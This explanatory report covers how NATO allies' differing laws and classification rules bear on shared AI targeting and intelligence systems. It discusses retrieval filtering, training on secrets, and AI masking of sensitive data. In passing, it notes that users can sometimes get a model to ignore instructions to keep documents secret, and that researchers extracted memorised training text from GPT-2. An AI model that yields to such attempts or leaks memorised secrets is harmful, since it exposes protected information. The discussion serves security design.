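Lithuania had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, but in July 2024 its government decided to leave the treaty banning them. It argued that Russia used them widely in Ukraine, that Lithuania's neighbours had not joined the ban, and that the country needed every available means of defence. The withdrawal, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. More than 47 countries, including Canada, Norway and Britain, expressed regret or concern but could not stop it.

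A state that withdraws from the Convention on Cluster Munitions must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Because Lithuania has withdrawn, the German brigade moving there will serve beside an army that may now buy a weapon Germany bans, but German lawyers had six months' warning. A defence ministry that changes its policy on AI need not give its allies any notice unless they have agreed on a notice period.

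### Which differences matter for AI

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans those weapons, but no comparable treaty bans AI targeting software. The allies differ mainly in the checks they must carry out and in who can hold them to account. Some of their duties are set by law, which courts can enforce or other states can invoke, while others are set by policy, which a ministry can rewrite or waive.

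| Text | Allies covered | Status | What it means for a system that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | 30, all except the United States and Turkey | Treaty law | Legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 30, all except the United States and Canada | Treaty law, with its own court | Right to life and, in some cases, a duty to investigate deaths abroad |
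| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The 23 that belong to the EU | EU law | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Directive 3000.09 | United States | Pentagon policy | Human judgement over the use of force by weapon systems |
| JSP 936 | Britain | Ministry policy | Risk assessment, testing and named officers for all defence AI |
| Position on autonomous weapons | France | Government policy | No fully autonomous lethal weapons |
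| Position on autonomous weapons | Netherlands | Government policy | Meaningful human control over weapons |

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to decide whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A buyer can use the seller's test results in this weapons review but must reach its own conclusion. It does not have to publish that conclusion or send it to allies, so thirty governments could review the same product without learning what the others found.

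Lawyers disagree about whether software that only suggests targets needs a legal review. The stronger argument is that it does, because software that shapes whom an army attacks is part of its method of warfare, especially when officers have little time to question the results. The opposing argument is that the software is an office tool, like a map, because a person still chooses the target and fires the weapon. States that accept the first argument still have to decide which updates require another review. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires weapons reviews, but it has conducted them under its own policy since 1974, so its practice differs less from that of the parties than its status suggests.

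The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", but how far that jurisdiction extends in foreign wars is unsettled. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case about NATO's 1999 bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. But in *Al-Skeini* (2011), it held that Britain owed duties to Iraqis killed in British security operations in Basra, where British forces had exercised public powers. The court's 2025 judgment against Russia over the war in Ukraine extended jurisdiction to people hit by Russian attacks, though it is unclear how the reasoning would apply to a single allied airstrike.

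*Hanan v. Germany* (2021) is the most relevant case for joint targeting, because it arose from an American airstrike at Kunduz that a German commander had requested. The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. A European ally may therefore have to explain its part in a strike even when another country's pilot dropped the bombs. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Canada.

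Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. An army in the EU can therefore buy a targeting program without meeting the Act's requirements.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a border police force, the company must comply with the Act, though the army's own use remains exempt. The Act also covers a military program that a police force later borrows. If the civilian use counts as high-risk, the supplier will have to document its data, keep logs and provide for human oversight once those duties apply. Allies could ask for copies of this documentation. That would be cheaper than demanding a separate military version, but civilian tests would not show how the system performs on a battlefield.

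### National policies on human decision

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A system that only proposes targets is outside the definition, but the directive's testing requirements can still apply if the system is part of a weapon that cues targets for an operator. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive, so an allied rule that borrowed the 2023 wording would need checking against the revision.

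Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, is broader because it covers AI throughout the defence ministry, including software unrelated to weapons. Its directive section binds the ministry's staff, but Parliament did not enact it as law. British policy also requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording allows a missile-defence system to act faster than a person could approve each shot.

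The French government rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in 2021 its defence ethics committee considered weapons with some autonomous functions acceptable if they remain under human command. The Netherlands has supported "meaningful human control" since its government accepted the advice of two expert councils in 2016. Dutch officials would look for human judgement throughout the process of choosing and attacking a target, not only at the moment of firing.

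All four countries could probably accept a decision-support system that leaves the choice of target to an officer. They would be more likely to disagree if the officer approved 80 suggestions an hour. None of the four policies sets a minimum time for considering a target.

### One convoy and three allies

NATO is already testing arrangements that would divide targeting work between countries. Its Next Generation Targeting programme aims to combine national data with AI tools and more than halve the time between information and decision, while people keep authority over attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. On the alliance's eastern flank, a data network would give allies a common data layer while letting each control its own information. An American general said AI could help generate thousands of options for attacking targets there, according to UA.News'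 *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*.

Suppose that, in a joint operation outside Europe, a Dutch drone films a line of lorries. A British headquarters runs targeting software, which marks them as military transport and proposes a strike. An American battery fires, and the lorries turn out to be carrying civilians.

The American officer who approved the strike had the most demanding duties. She had to take feasible precautions to verify the target and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The United States accepts duties of this kind under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined Protocol I. A mistake is not necessarily a violation, because a commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time. She may have acted lawfully if she checked a second source and found nothing wrong, but her position would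 be much weaker if she approved the suggestion after a few seconds because the software was usually right.

Britain could be treated as taking part in an attack even if it only runs the software. Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to take precautions, and a headquarters that ranks targets is arguably planning one. Britain would also need to show that it had considered a weapons review and followed JSP 936. After *Hanan*, it should expect a claim that it must investigate its own part in the deaths.

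The Netherlands supplied only video, so its duties are lighter. It still has to follow the law of war, its own restrictions on sharing data and its policy on human control. The Dutch could reasonably require that nobody use the video for a strike without human review. They would also need to disclose any defects they knew of, such as a camera clock that was ten minutes slow. The EU AI Act would not apply if all this equipment were used only for military purposes.

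### When help becomes shared responsibility

Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets out the general rule on assistance. A state is responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. Lawyers dispute whether the helping state must intend to assist the violation or knowledge is enough. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as reflecting customary law in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

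Britain or the Netherlands can therefore be responsible under this rule for assisting the American strike only if the strike itself was unlawful. Poor software alone is not enough, although either state could still have broken duties of its own.

The rule also works differently when allies have different treaty duties. If an American cluster attack complied with all the law that binds the United States, Article 16 would not make the Dutch responsible for helping. But the cluster convention bans such assistance directly, so they would still be responsible unless the convention's Article 21 excused them. No comparable treaty covers AI. If Dutch policy requires ten minutes of human review and American policy does not, an American officer who takes two minutes has not broken international law merely by falling short of the Dutch requirement, and the Dutch have not assisted an unlawful act merely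 by supplying the video.

Knowledge is the hardest element to prove in a shared system. The Dutch probably did not know that one video would contribute to an unlawful strike. But suppose Britain had warned them a month earlier that the software often mistook civilian lorries for military ones, and that American officers were approving its suggestions without checking. If the Dutch kept sending video without asking for any change, they would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

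This gives governments a reason to avoid warnings, since a government that receives fewer may appear less responsible for failures. An alliance can counter this by requiring every user to accept failure reports and record how it responded. All 32 allies have also promised, in Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, to "ensure respect" for those conventions. The ICRC reads this as a duty to influence partners, while the United States takes a narrower view. Deliberately avoiding failure reports would be hard to reconcile with the promise on either reading.

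Each country in the example would need different records to defend its decision or discover its mistake:

| Ally | Records it should keep | What they would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Original video with time and place, known defects, limits on use, recipients, and warnings received about the software | Whether the data was sound and what the Dutch knew when they shared it |
| Britain | Model version, settings, test results for similar footage, legal review, the suggestion itself and earlier fault reports | Whether Britain had good reason to run this version for this use |
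| United States | What the officer saw, other sources checked, time spent, estimate of civilian harm, weapon chosen and assessment after the strike | Whether the officer took the precautions that the law requires |

The records also need a common reference number for each suggestion and timestamps from synchronized clocks. Otherwise an investigator might have three complete files and be unable to prove that they concern the same convoy.

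### Common law or agreed evidence

One could argue from this example that common rules for AI require common law. A commander cannot easily plan around 32 legal systems, especially when the software works in seconds. If Britain must investigate a death and the United States need not investigate it in the same way, victims may be treated differently depending on which country's forces were responsible. States with strict rules might also pass the questionable part of an operation to an ally with looser ones. Campaigners made much the same complaint about Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

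These drawbacks are real, but requiring allies to have the same laws would probably mean having no common rules at all. The United States has stayed outside Protocol I for nearly half a century and could not join the European Convention on Human Rights, which is open only to members of the Council of Europe and the EU. Allies with opposite duties on cluster munitions have still fought together by identifying which acts each could perform and telling commanders about those limits. AI should be easier to handle this way because allies' laws overlap much more there than on cluster munitions.

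The alternative is to agree on evidence and let each state judge it under its own law. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and then NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, argued for something close to this at a conference on geospatial intelligence (information from maps and satellite images). Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports his concern that each of the 32 members is responsible for its own AI policies and regulations, which complicates sharing intelligence.

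Lynch described two allies whose AI models, trained on different national images, send a commander contradictory reports. *NATO's GEOINT Imperative* (Zoldi, 2026) quotes him asking, "Which one does the commander use?" Lynch wanted agreed standards for how states train and document models, how they label AI-enabled products, and what level of confidence is usable in a given situation, but he did not propose a single AI law. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he also called for common rules on data use and on who may receive information, which he described as "unglamorous work".

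A confidence figure needs documentation because its reliability depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles where the model is used. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. On a road with 1,000 vehicles, 200 of them military, it marks 180 military and 40 civilian vehicles, so about 82 per cent of its marks are right. On a road where only 20 of the 1,000 are military, it marks 18 military and 49 civilian vehicles, so about 27 per cent of its marks are right. An officer who trusted the model on the first road should be very wary of it on the second, even though its error rates have not changed.

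Dutch, British and American lawyers could all use these figures without agreeing on a legal test. The Dutch might allow the software only on roads where civilian traffic is rare, while the Americans might allow it elsewhere if a drone crew checked every mark. NATO would have to record both decisions in a form the software could apply, as its team already does with limits on using an ally's images.

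Governments would need to make most of these judgements in advance, for each version and type of use. Officers cannot consult three legal departments about every lorry if the network is to halve decision times. The officer would still judge the particular target, but she would know before the operation which allies' data she could use and what checks those allies required.

Agreed evidence requires some binding promises. Allies would have to define errors the same way, keep the records for a fixed period, and warn each other before withdrawing approval. They could put these duties in a NATO standard or a contract without changing their laws on the use of force. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues for a similar approach to intelligence networks, with common standards and verifiable technical safeguards while allies keep ownership of their data.

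Lynch also stressed personal trust. He said that in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, approvals that should have taken weeks came in days because the officials knew one another. Such trust can speed up a decision to share a satellite image, but it is less useful to a prosecutor who later has to establish why an officer believed a convoy was military.

The cluster shells in Germany show the weakness of relying on evidence, because the United States tested them and classified the results. If it also classified AI error rates, its allies could apply their own laws only to an American summary. A British investigator of the convoy strike would have a similar problem, because the log of what the American officer saw would be on a classified American network.

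## Classified data in a shared AI system

A British investigator could hold the highest clearance her government grants and still have no right to read the American log of the convoy strike. Her clearance means that her government trusts her with secrets up to a certain level. Other rules determine which of those secrets she may see, and they still apply after an AI system has searched, combined or summarised the documents.

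### Why a clearance is not enough

According to *NATO Security Briefing II*, training material from the US defence department, anyone who wants access to NATO information, such as a NATO SECRET document, needs the right clearance, a briefing on NATO's rules and a "need to know" the contents for their work. Rank, post or level of clearance alone is not enough. A secret report on a bridge may therefore be open to a sergeant planning a supply convoy but not to a general with no part in the operation.

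Under originator control, the state that produced information decides who else may receive it. NATO has long relaxed this principle within the alliance. Under Cold War rules that NATO has since declassified, one member's information could circulate to people in other member states who needed it without the originator's permission, though it remained the originator's property. Sending NATO information to a non-member requires the originator's approval, which DoD staff must seek through a NATO committee.

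An ally that does not want to share a document with the whole alliance can keep it out of NATO's system and share it under a national marking. The American marking REL TO, followed by country codes, lists the states that may receive a document. The Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, allowed staff to use it only after officials had approved disclosure. NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", keeps a document from all other countries. According to DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, the marking can apply to some unclassified information and excludes even foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. It is stricter on this last point than Lutnick's order on Mythos 5, which did not count permanent residents as foreigners.

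The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) requires anyone who thinks a marking is too strict to consult the originator rather than simply change it, even at the lowest classification level. Only a government or an international organisation can be an originator. Companies may create classified information under contract, but they do not control its marking. Under this rule, a company whose software writes a report for NATO could not decide who may read it.

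### The rule for combined information

An answer drawn from several documents takes the highest classification among them, and it may go only to states allowed to see all of them. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, set out a detailed version in a 2016 manual. American analysts mark each paragraph separately and derive the marking of the whole document from those marks. If source *i* has classification *cᵢ*, and *Rᵢ* is the set of states allowed to see it, then an answer from *n* sources has:

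classification = max(*c₁*, …, *cₙ*)

audience = *R₁* ∩ *R₂* ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

The symbol ∩ keeps only the states that appear in both sets. Suppose an officer asks whether bombers at a Russian air base are preparing to attack, and the answer draws on three documents:

| Source | Classification | States allowed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO assessment of the base | Secret | All 32 members |
| British report on intercepted radio messages | Secret | Britain, Canada, Netherlands, Norway, United States |
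| German analysis of satellite images | Secret | Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland |
| Answer using all three | Secret | Britain, Netherlands, Norway |

Germany may not read the answer, even though it wrote one of the documents the answer draws on. If the officer leaves out the British report, the answer can go to nine states instead of three. The omission matters little if the satellite images show the same thing. But if the intercepted messages in the report are the only sign that crews are loading missiles, the other six states will receive a falsely reassuring answer.

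The number of allies allowed to see an answer falls quickly as the answer draws on more documents. If each document had a 10 per cent chance of excluding any given ally, an answer based on ten documents would be open to about 11 of the 32 allies on average, and one based on 50 would usually be open to none. In practice the number would fall more slowly, because governments tend to exclude the same allies each time.

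Missing labels further reduce the data that allies can share. Under ODNI's manual, a single paragraph without a release marking makes an otherwise releasable document NOFORN. Until mid-2017, the manual also let agencies omit paragraph marks from raw mission data and some satellite imagery products, but analysts could not use those documents as sources for new classified ones. AI systems are especially useful for such material, so someone may have to label a large archive before a shared system can use it.

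Under American rules, classified information keeps its markings after paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form", which fairly describes what a language model does. Lubecke left open whether, in Maven, a summary of an image marked "not for targeting" would inherit that restriction. The logic of the American rules suggests that it should. The rules also require an identifiable person to take responsibility for marking the new document and to list its sources. Software can compile the list, but a government would have to decide who is responsible for the marking.

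Combined information sometimes needs a higher classification than any of its sources. The position of one fuel lorry may be harmless, but the positions of 200 may reveal where an army is about to attack. ODNI calls raising the level for this reason "classification by compilation" and requires the person who does it to explain why. A program that applies the formula above would set the level too low in such cases, even though combining scattered details is one of the main reasons to use AI on intelligence.

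### Models that look documents up

A shared system can keep the documents in a database and use a language model trained only on public text. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The documents do not change the model itself.

This design suits the combination rule well. Before the search, the software can remove every document the user is not allowed to see. It can then calculate a label for the answer from the passages it gave to the model. It has to count all of them, including those the answer does not cite, because the model may have used a passage without citing it. Retrieving 40 passages just in case will therefore make the label narrower than necessary.

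The filter has to work before the model reads anything. Giving the model every document and telling it to keep some secret would be much weaker, since users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. NATO already has standards for labelling data and binding the labels to files, so it has part of what the filter needs. Checking "need to know" is harder to automate than checking nationality. The software might infer it from an officer's assigned tasks, but those change quickly in a crisis.

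Filtering documents only by each user's access can also cause confusion in a multinational headquarters. If a Norwegian and a Spanish officer ask how many launchers are at a site, the Norwegian may be told six and the Spaniard four, and neither will know why. The Norwegian may not be free to correct her colleague. It would often be better to choose the audience for the answer before asking. The system could then search only documents open to everyone in the planning team, and tell users with wider access that a separate search might add something. That notice would have to be private, because disclosing that a secret document exists can reveal sensitive information.

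Documents are also easy to withdraw if the system looks them up each time it answers. If Germany discovers that its satellite analysis is wrong, it can remove the file, and the next answer will not use it. The system would still need a record of which earlier answers used the file, so that someone could warn the people who received them.

Those records are hard to use for oversight because the log of an answer for three states contains secrets that only those three may see. If Poland is not one of them and Polish soldiers die after a headquarters acts on the answer, a Polish investigator cannot read the full log. The allies could reduce the problem by keeping a second log with the time, model version, type of request and any known error, but without the source material. They would have to agree in advance that all users could see it. Otherwise, every originator would need to approve its release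 after the accident.

### Models trained on secrets

Training a model on secret documents is riskier. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the text. The model can memorise parts of the documents, but it does not store them as separate files that somebody could lock or delete. In 2020, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating large amounts of text and looking for signs of memorisation.

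A model trained on the three documents about the air base might reveal any of them in reply to any question. Under the combination rule, all its output would be secret and open only to Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, even replies unrelated to the base. One NOFORN document in a training set of 100,000 would make every answer NOFORN. The list of sources for each answer would be the whole training set.

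ODNI's manual predates ChatGPT and does not mention trained models, so governments could write a more lenient rule for these models. Governments already treat people more leniently. An American analyst who has read thousands of NOFORN reports may still write a paper for allies, because her employer trusts her to know which sources she used and can punish her if she leaks the others. A model, however, cannot reliably trace its answers to particular training documents, and punishment does not deter it.

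A better argument for leniency comes from differential privacy, a method of adding random noise during training. Its basic form guarantees that adding or removing one document changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of *e^ε*, where a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. With *ε* = 1, that factor is about 2.72, but if the same secret appears in five documents, the factor for all five together is *e⁵*, or about 148. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate. An originator used to deciding yes or no about each recipient would have to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead, and governments may be unwilling to do that for secrets such as a spy's name.

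The strict rule seems excessive for some image-recognition models. A model trained on secret photographs might output only "air-defence radar, 94 per cent" and a box around the object. These outputs could still reveal something, because accurate recognition of a rare radar suggests that the model's owner has good photographs of one. But an originator could reasonably release the labels and boxes to all 32 allies while withholding the weights and photographs. Originator control allows this if every state that supplied photographs agrees.

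In May 2026 Lynch, the NATO intelligence official, argued that national and commercial partners across the alliance should use one common AI model and interface, according to Military Times. He also noted that AI adds the question of "whose model to use on what training data". A common language model would be workable if allies trained it only on public text and documents open to all its users, then let it look up other material. If they trained it on everything they had, there might be no one who was cleared to see all of that material and therefore allowed to use the model.

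Another reason to keep classified documents out of training data is that their originators may later want to withdraw them. The only dependable way to remove a document from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which can be slow and expensive. An originator that shared a file for one operation might in effect be unable to withdraw it for as long as the model is in use.

### Separate copies and human reviewers

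Allies could train a separate copy of the model for each group of states that shares documents. Coalition networks are similar in that everything on a network has an agreed audience. The weakness is the number of groups, since 32 members can form more than four billion combinations. Even if only 20 matter in practice, NATO would need 20 models. Each would learn from less data than a single common model, and a test result for one would not hold for the others. Officers who belonged to two groups could also carry an answer from one group to the other, perhaps without noticing.

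The NCIA, the agency that would bear the cost, is already short of staff. It has about 4,500 employees and 300 vacant technical posts, according to *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends on a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. NATO has bought its own processors for AI, but the agency's Dylan Browne warned at the conference that both hardware and models age quickly.

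A human reviewer can instead read each answer and decide whether it may go to more states. This keeps a responsible person in charge, and she may notice that harmless details together reveal a secret. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each answer can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 answers a day would take 21 reviewers. The delay also matters. The Atlantic Council cites a claim that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from about 72 hours to two minutes. Ukraine runs Delta for its own armed forces, so sharing data among its users is far easier than sharing it among 32 governments would be.

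The reviewer may also lack the access she needs. If she sees only the finished answer, she cannot recognise a paraphrase of a document she has never read. Only an officer from Britain, the Netherlands or Norway could see all three sources on the air base, and even she could not authorise wider sharing of British and German secrets on her own. Each originator would have to review its own part or delegate the decision. Under pressure, reviewers would probably either refuse anything doubtful or approve nearly everything.

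### The warfighting cloud

In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of 8 July 2026, NATO leaders said they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A cloud is a pool of computers that many users share over a network. The quoted sentence gives no deadline, supplier or classification level, and the declaration does not explain how members would share secrets.

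Browne said NATO had already deployed a public cloud on 15,000 devices and approved commercial cloud services for work up to NATO RESTRICTED. He estimated that such work makes up about 80 per cent of administrative and operational work. Policy does not allow NATO SECRET data in a commercial cloud. Browne left open whether more sensitive work would move to commercial clouds, and expected a gradual shift, probably to a mixture of cloud and local computers. NATO runs smaller AI models on its own machines for intelligence and logistics.

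In November 2025 the NCIA signed a multimillion-dollar contract for a version of Google Cloud's service that runs without an internet connection, to be used by a joint NATO-Ukrainian analysis and training centre in Poland. Isolation makes it harder for outsiders to steal data, but it does not give Ukrainian staff the right to read it. Because Ukraine is not a NATO member, the originators of classified information must approve its release to Ukrainian officers.

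David Appel of Amazon Web Services argued at the same conference that states can share a common architecture and remain independent, because they can keep national secrets separate while sharing suitably classified data with allies. Amazon sells cloud services and has an interest in this conclusion, but the Atlantic Council has made a similar proposal for intelligence networks, which would also set firm requirements for cloud suppliers. Neither proposal addresses the hardest cases, in which the most useful detail about a target may be in the data that states keep separate.

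If data is held in the cloud, originators must also trust the people who maintain the cloud's computers. Encryption protects stored files, but computers usually have to decrypt data to work on it. Germany's refusal to let industry staff into its national database reflects the same concern. In November 2026 NATO acknowledged that it increasingly depends on commercial digital infrastructure outside military control, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

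Even commercial data is hard to share. Lynch said the allies exchange it through exceptions and workarounds, and called for new contract frameworks and classification guides. A satellite company's licence may let one ministry use an image but not share it with the other 31 allies. NATO could settle these terms before it buys the data, which would be much easier than persuading governments to release their own secrets.

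### Vandier's proposal to mask secrets

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's modernisation command, told journalists in Brussels on 25 November 2026 that the allies already had the technology to connect their weapons through AI. But they lacked the ability to share classified data at scale, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He described keeping secrets in a commercial cloud as a major problem, but thought AI could help by masking sensitive data and passing on only what an operation needed.

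Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد رسم ملامح الحرب ويعزّز التنسيق العسكري داخل «الناتو»*, citing AFP, reports that Vandier said an ally does not always have to share all its information. He said AI could select the useful part and withhold the rest. He also warned that NATO would certainly lose a war if it slowed everything down.

Masking builds on the well-established practice of writing less sensitive versions of intelligence reports by leaving out sources and methods. An artillery unit needs to know where a launcher is and how recently it was seen, but rarely which satellite photographed it. Software that could write such versions in seconds would make a lot of intelligence usable.

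Details that seem harmless can expose the source of intelligence. If a report gives a launcher's position to within a metre and the exact time of the sighting, an expert may work out which satellite was overhead and how good its camera is. Someone could also piece together hidden details from the answers to 20 slightly different questions. Even a system that masked 99.9 per cent of answers correctly would expose secrets in ten of every 10,000.

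Masking can also remove data that an ally needs. ECFR points out that Link 16 already has a similar problem. Each radar system discards uncertain echoes as clutter before it shares anything, although combining them with data from other sensors might reveal a target that no single system could detect. An AI masker that withheld apparently irrelevant data would cause the same problem.

Hiding sources can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose Britain and the Netherlands each report a launcher in a forest, and both reports rest on the same American image. Once the software removes the source, a Norwegian commander may think two allies have confirmed the sighting independently. The originators could attach the same code to every report based on one image, without identifying the satellite. They would have to agree on the codes and keep an enemy from learning too much from the pattern.

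The hardest problem is trusting the masking system, because it must read the unmasked secrets to decide what to hide. If NATO ran one central masker, it would therefore require much of the sharing that it was supposed to make unnecessary. Every originator would have to trust the software, the people who maintain it and whoever approves its updates. Under the combination rule, only states allowed to see all the documents could inspect everything that went into the masker, and there might be no such state. The United States could not send it a NOFORN document without changing the marking or making an exception.

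Each state could more realistically run a masker on its own network and release only the result, so that no foreign engineer would need to see the unmasked documents. Because software has no authority to change a marking, the government would first have to approve a category of output for a named audience. It might, for example, let all 32 allies see a vehicle's type and its position to the nearest 100 metres, ten minutes after the sighting. A fixed form like this is much easier to check than a paragraph written by a language model. Browne's "policy through code", in which software continuously checks whether systems follow the rules, would suit it well, though a program can verify only that the fields comply, not whether the government was wise to release them.

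A common test could give allies some confidence in each other's masking software. Each state could start with old reports for which its officers had written releasable versions, and compare the software's choices with the officers'. A separate team would then try to recover the hidden details, including by asking repeated questions. The team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a leak to show with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate was below 0.1 per cent in similar use, and a clever attacker might still find a case that the trials missed. The testers would also have to count useful facts that the software wrongly withheld, because software that hid everything would pass a test that counted only leaks.

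The allies could share the test method and overall scores without sharing their documents. If several states used the same software and one of them found a leak, it would need to warn the others quickly, even if the leaked document was too secret for them to see. The warning could identify the software version and the kind of question that caused the leak, but it would arrive in time only if the document's originator had approved the wording in advance.

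## The Afghan Mission Network and the coalition networks that followed

Allies in Afghanistan struggled to share secrets. They solved much of the problem by agreeing in advance on one classification level and one group of recipients. From 2010, the Afghan Mission Network connected the coalition's military networks on those terms. States kept their own laws and equipment but had to meet certain conditions before connecting. NATO has since made the arrangement permanent. Entry conditions like these are probably the most promising way to enforce AI rules among states that won't accept a common authority, though they would be hard to apply to the United States.

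### Separate networks in one war

The war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, and NATO took over the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in 2003. The force started with about 5,000 troops in and near Kabul. By 2010 it had well over 100,000 troops from 48 countries across Afghanistan.

These troops used four main networks, according to *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network*, a 2014 study for the US Army by RAND, an American research organisation. One was SIPRNet, the US military's secret network, which foreigners could not use. The others were a limited network for the American-led counterterrorism coalition, ISAF's secret network and NATO's. Including smaller networks, there were as many as 30, and no commander had access to them all, according to *Afghanistan alters some fundamentals of battlefield communications*, a 2011 magazine article.

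If an American drone filmed men digging beside a road that a Canadian convoy was about to use, and the report went onto SIPRNet, the Canadians could not see it. Someone had to notice that they needed the report, get permission to release it and copy it to another network. By then the convoy might have left.

AFCEA reports that commanders could not get the latest information in time to make good decisions, largely because they had no single classified network. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of ISAF in 2009, believed that the limits on sharing information were significantly affecting operations and the protection of troops. Neither RAND nor AFCEA estimates how many missions failed or soldiers died as a result. Brigadier Andy Bristow, chief of staff of the British contingent, called a shared network "the basic prerequisite for combat operations" and found it almost extraordinary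 that anyone would think it unusual, according to Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network*.

RAND gives three reasons why the networks stayed apart for so long. Each country had its own habits for handling information, security concerns outweighed operational needs, and the systems were hard to connect. Engineers made some progress on connecting them. In 2005 and 2006 the United States set up an email exchange with other NATO countries, and Britain linked its system to ISAF's.

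Militaries usually connect networks with different classifications through a guard, a device that inspects each item before it crosses. Guards work well on data in a fixed format, such as an aircraft's position, but are much worse at checking Word files and PDFs, which officers use to explain what they have seen. One American project to share data across networks did not solve the problem, and the Pentagon ended the first phase of another in early 2011 after a budget cut.

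At a conference in Qatar in 2008, participants concluded that passing such files through guards would "break your sharing" and still not manage the risks well. They proposed removing the boundary by having everyone working on the Afghan mission use one network at one classification.

### McChrystal's order

McChrystal's predecessor, General David McKiernan, endorsed the idea in early 2009. McChrystal then required every coalition state to share its mission data on the new network, and in January 2010 he ordered American forces to move their most important data there. RAND says the network began operating in 2010, while AFCEA gives the date as 23 October 2009.

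The American move mattered most because the United States had by far the most troops and sensors. In Route Fifty's *Battlefield network connects allied forces in Afghanistan* (2010), an American general said the military first had to give up two norms: that only American commanders led American units, and that American forces fought on SIPRNet. McChrystal could order this under both national and NATO authority because he commanded both the American forces in Afghanistan and ISAF.

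ISAF's secret network became the core of the Afghan Mission Network. Slides from a 2012 event held by NDIA, an American defence industry association, show national systems from the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy connected to it. A secretariat in Mons coordinated the arrangement, and 48 states were using the network by 2011. RAND says the coalition funded and maintained it through NATO, though people often describe it as an American project. The United States supplied its own large extension, and its Central Command helped pay for testing.

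The network began with chat, telephone calls, email, web pages and video meetings. States later added incident reports and the positions of friendly forces. They organised the data around eight "mission threads", each covering all the steps in a task such as evacuating a casualty, from the first call for help to the arrival at hospital. The threads helped settle who needed to see what, because everyone involved in evacuations, whatever their nationality, could share information about them.

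Releasing information to one agreed audience also avoided most of the trouble with combining documents that have different release markings, but states had to relax some of their security rules. RAND treats this trade-off as unavoidable, since tighter protection of information made it harder for allies to work together. The coalition never shared everything, because a state could still keep its most sensitive intelligence on its own network.

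The most useful precedent for AI is how the coalition handled upgrades. An American-led programme called Coalition Interoperability Assurance and Validation reviewed every new technology before it went onto the network. Its engineers tested whole mission threads in laboratories outside Afghanistan, so soldiers did not have to find the faults. The programme's officials later worked with other nations to apply its methods elsewhere, according to AFCEA's *Working Toward Worldwide Interoperability*.

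RAND concludes that the network gave commanders a better understanding of the situation. The evidence is reasonable but not strong. The researchers relied on documents, site visits and interviews, largely with people who had built or maintained the network, and they did not measure how long a warning took to reach another country's troops before and after 2010. Still, NATO and the United States both decided to build on the model, which suggests that their officers found it at least somewhat useful.

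### From a wartime fix to standing rules

The Afghan network closed in August 2021. RAND had advised the US military to prepare for the next coalition, because partners would arrive with whatever equipment and security rules they already had. At a minimum, they would need to agree on governance, standards and instructions for joining before the new network began operating.

NATO had begun this work during the war. Its Military Committee, which represents the members' chiefs of defence, agreed on a concept in 2012, and Federated Mission Networking followed in 2015. It is a set of rules and templates that commanders use to build a separate network for each operation or exercise. The Military Committee directs it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*. The participating states, called affiliates, promise to keep their equipment secure and compatible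 with the common standards. They retain command of everything they connect.

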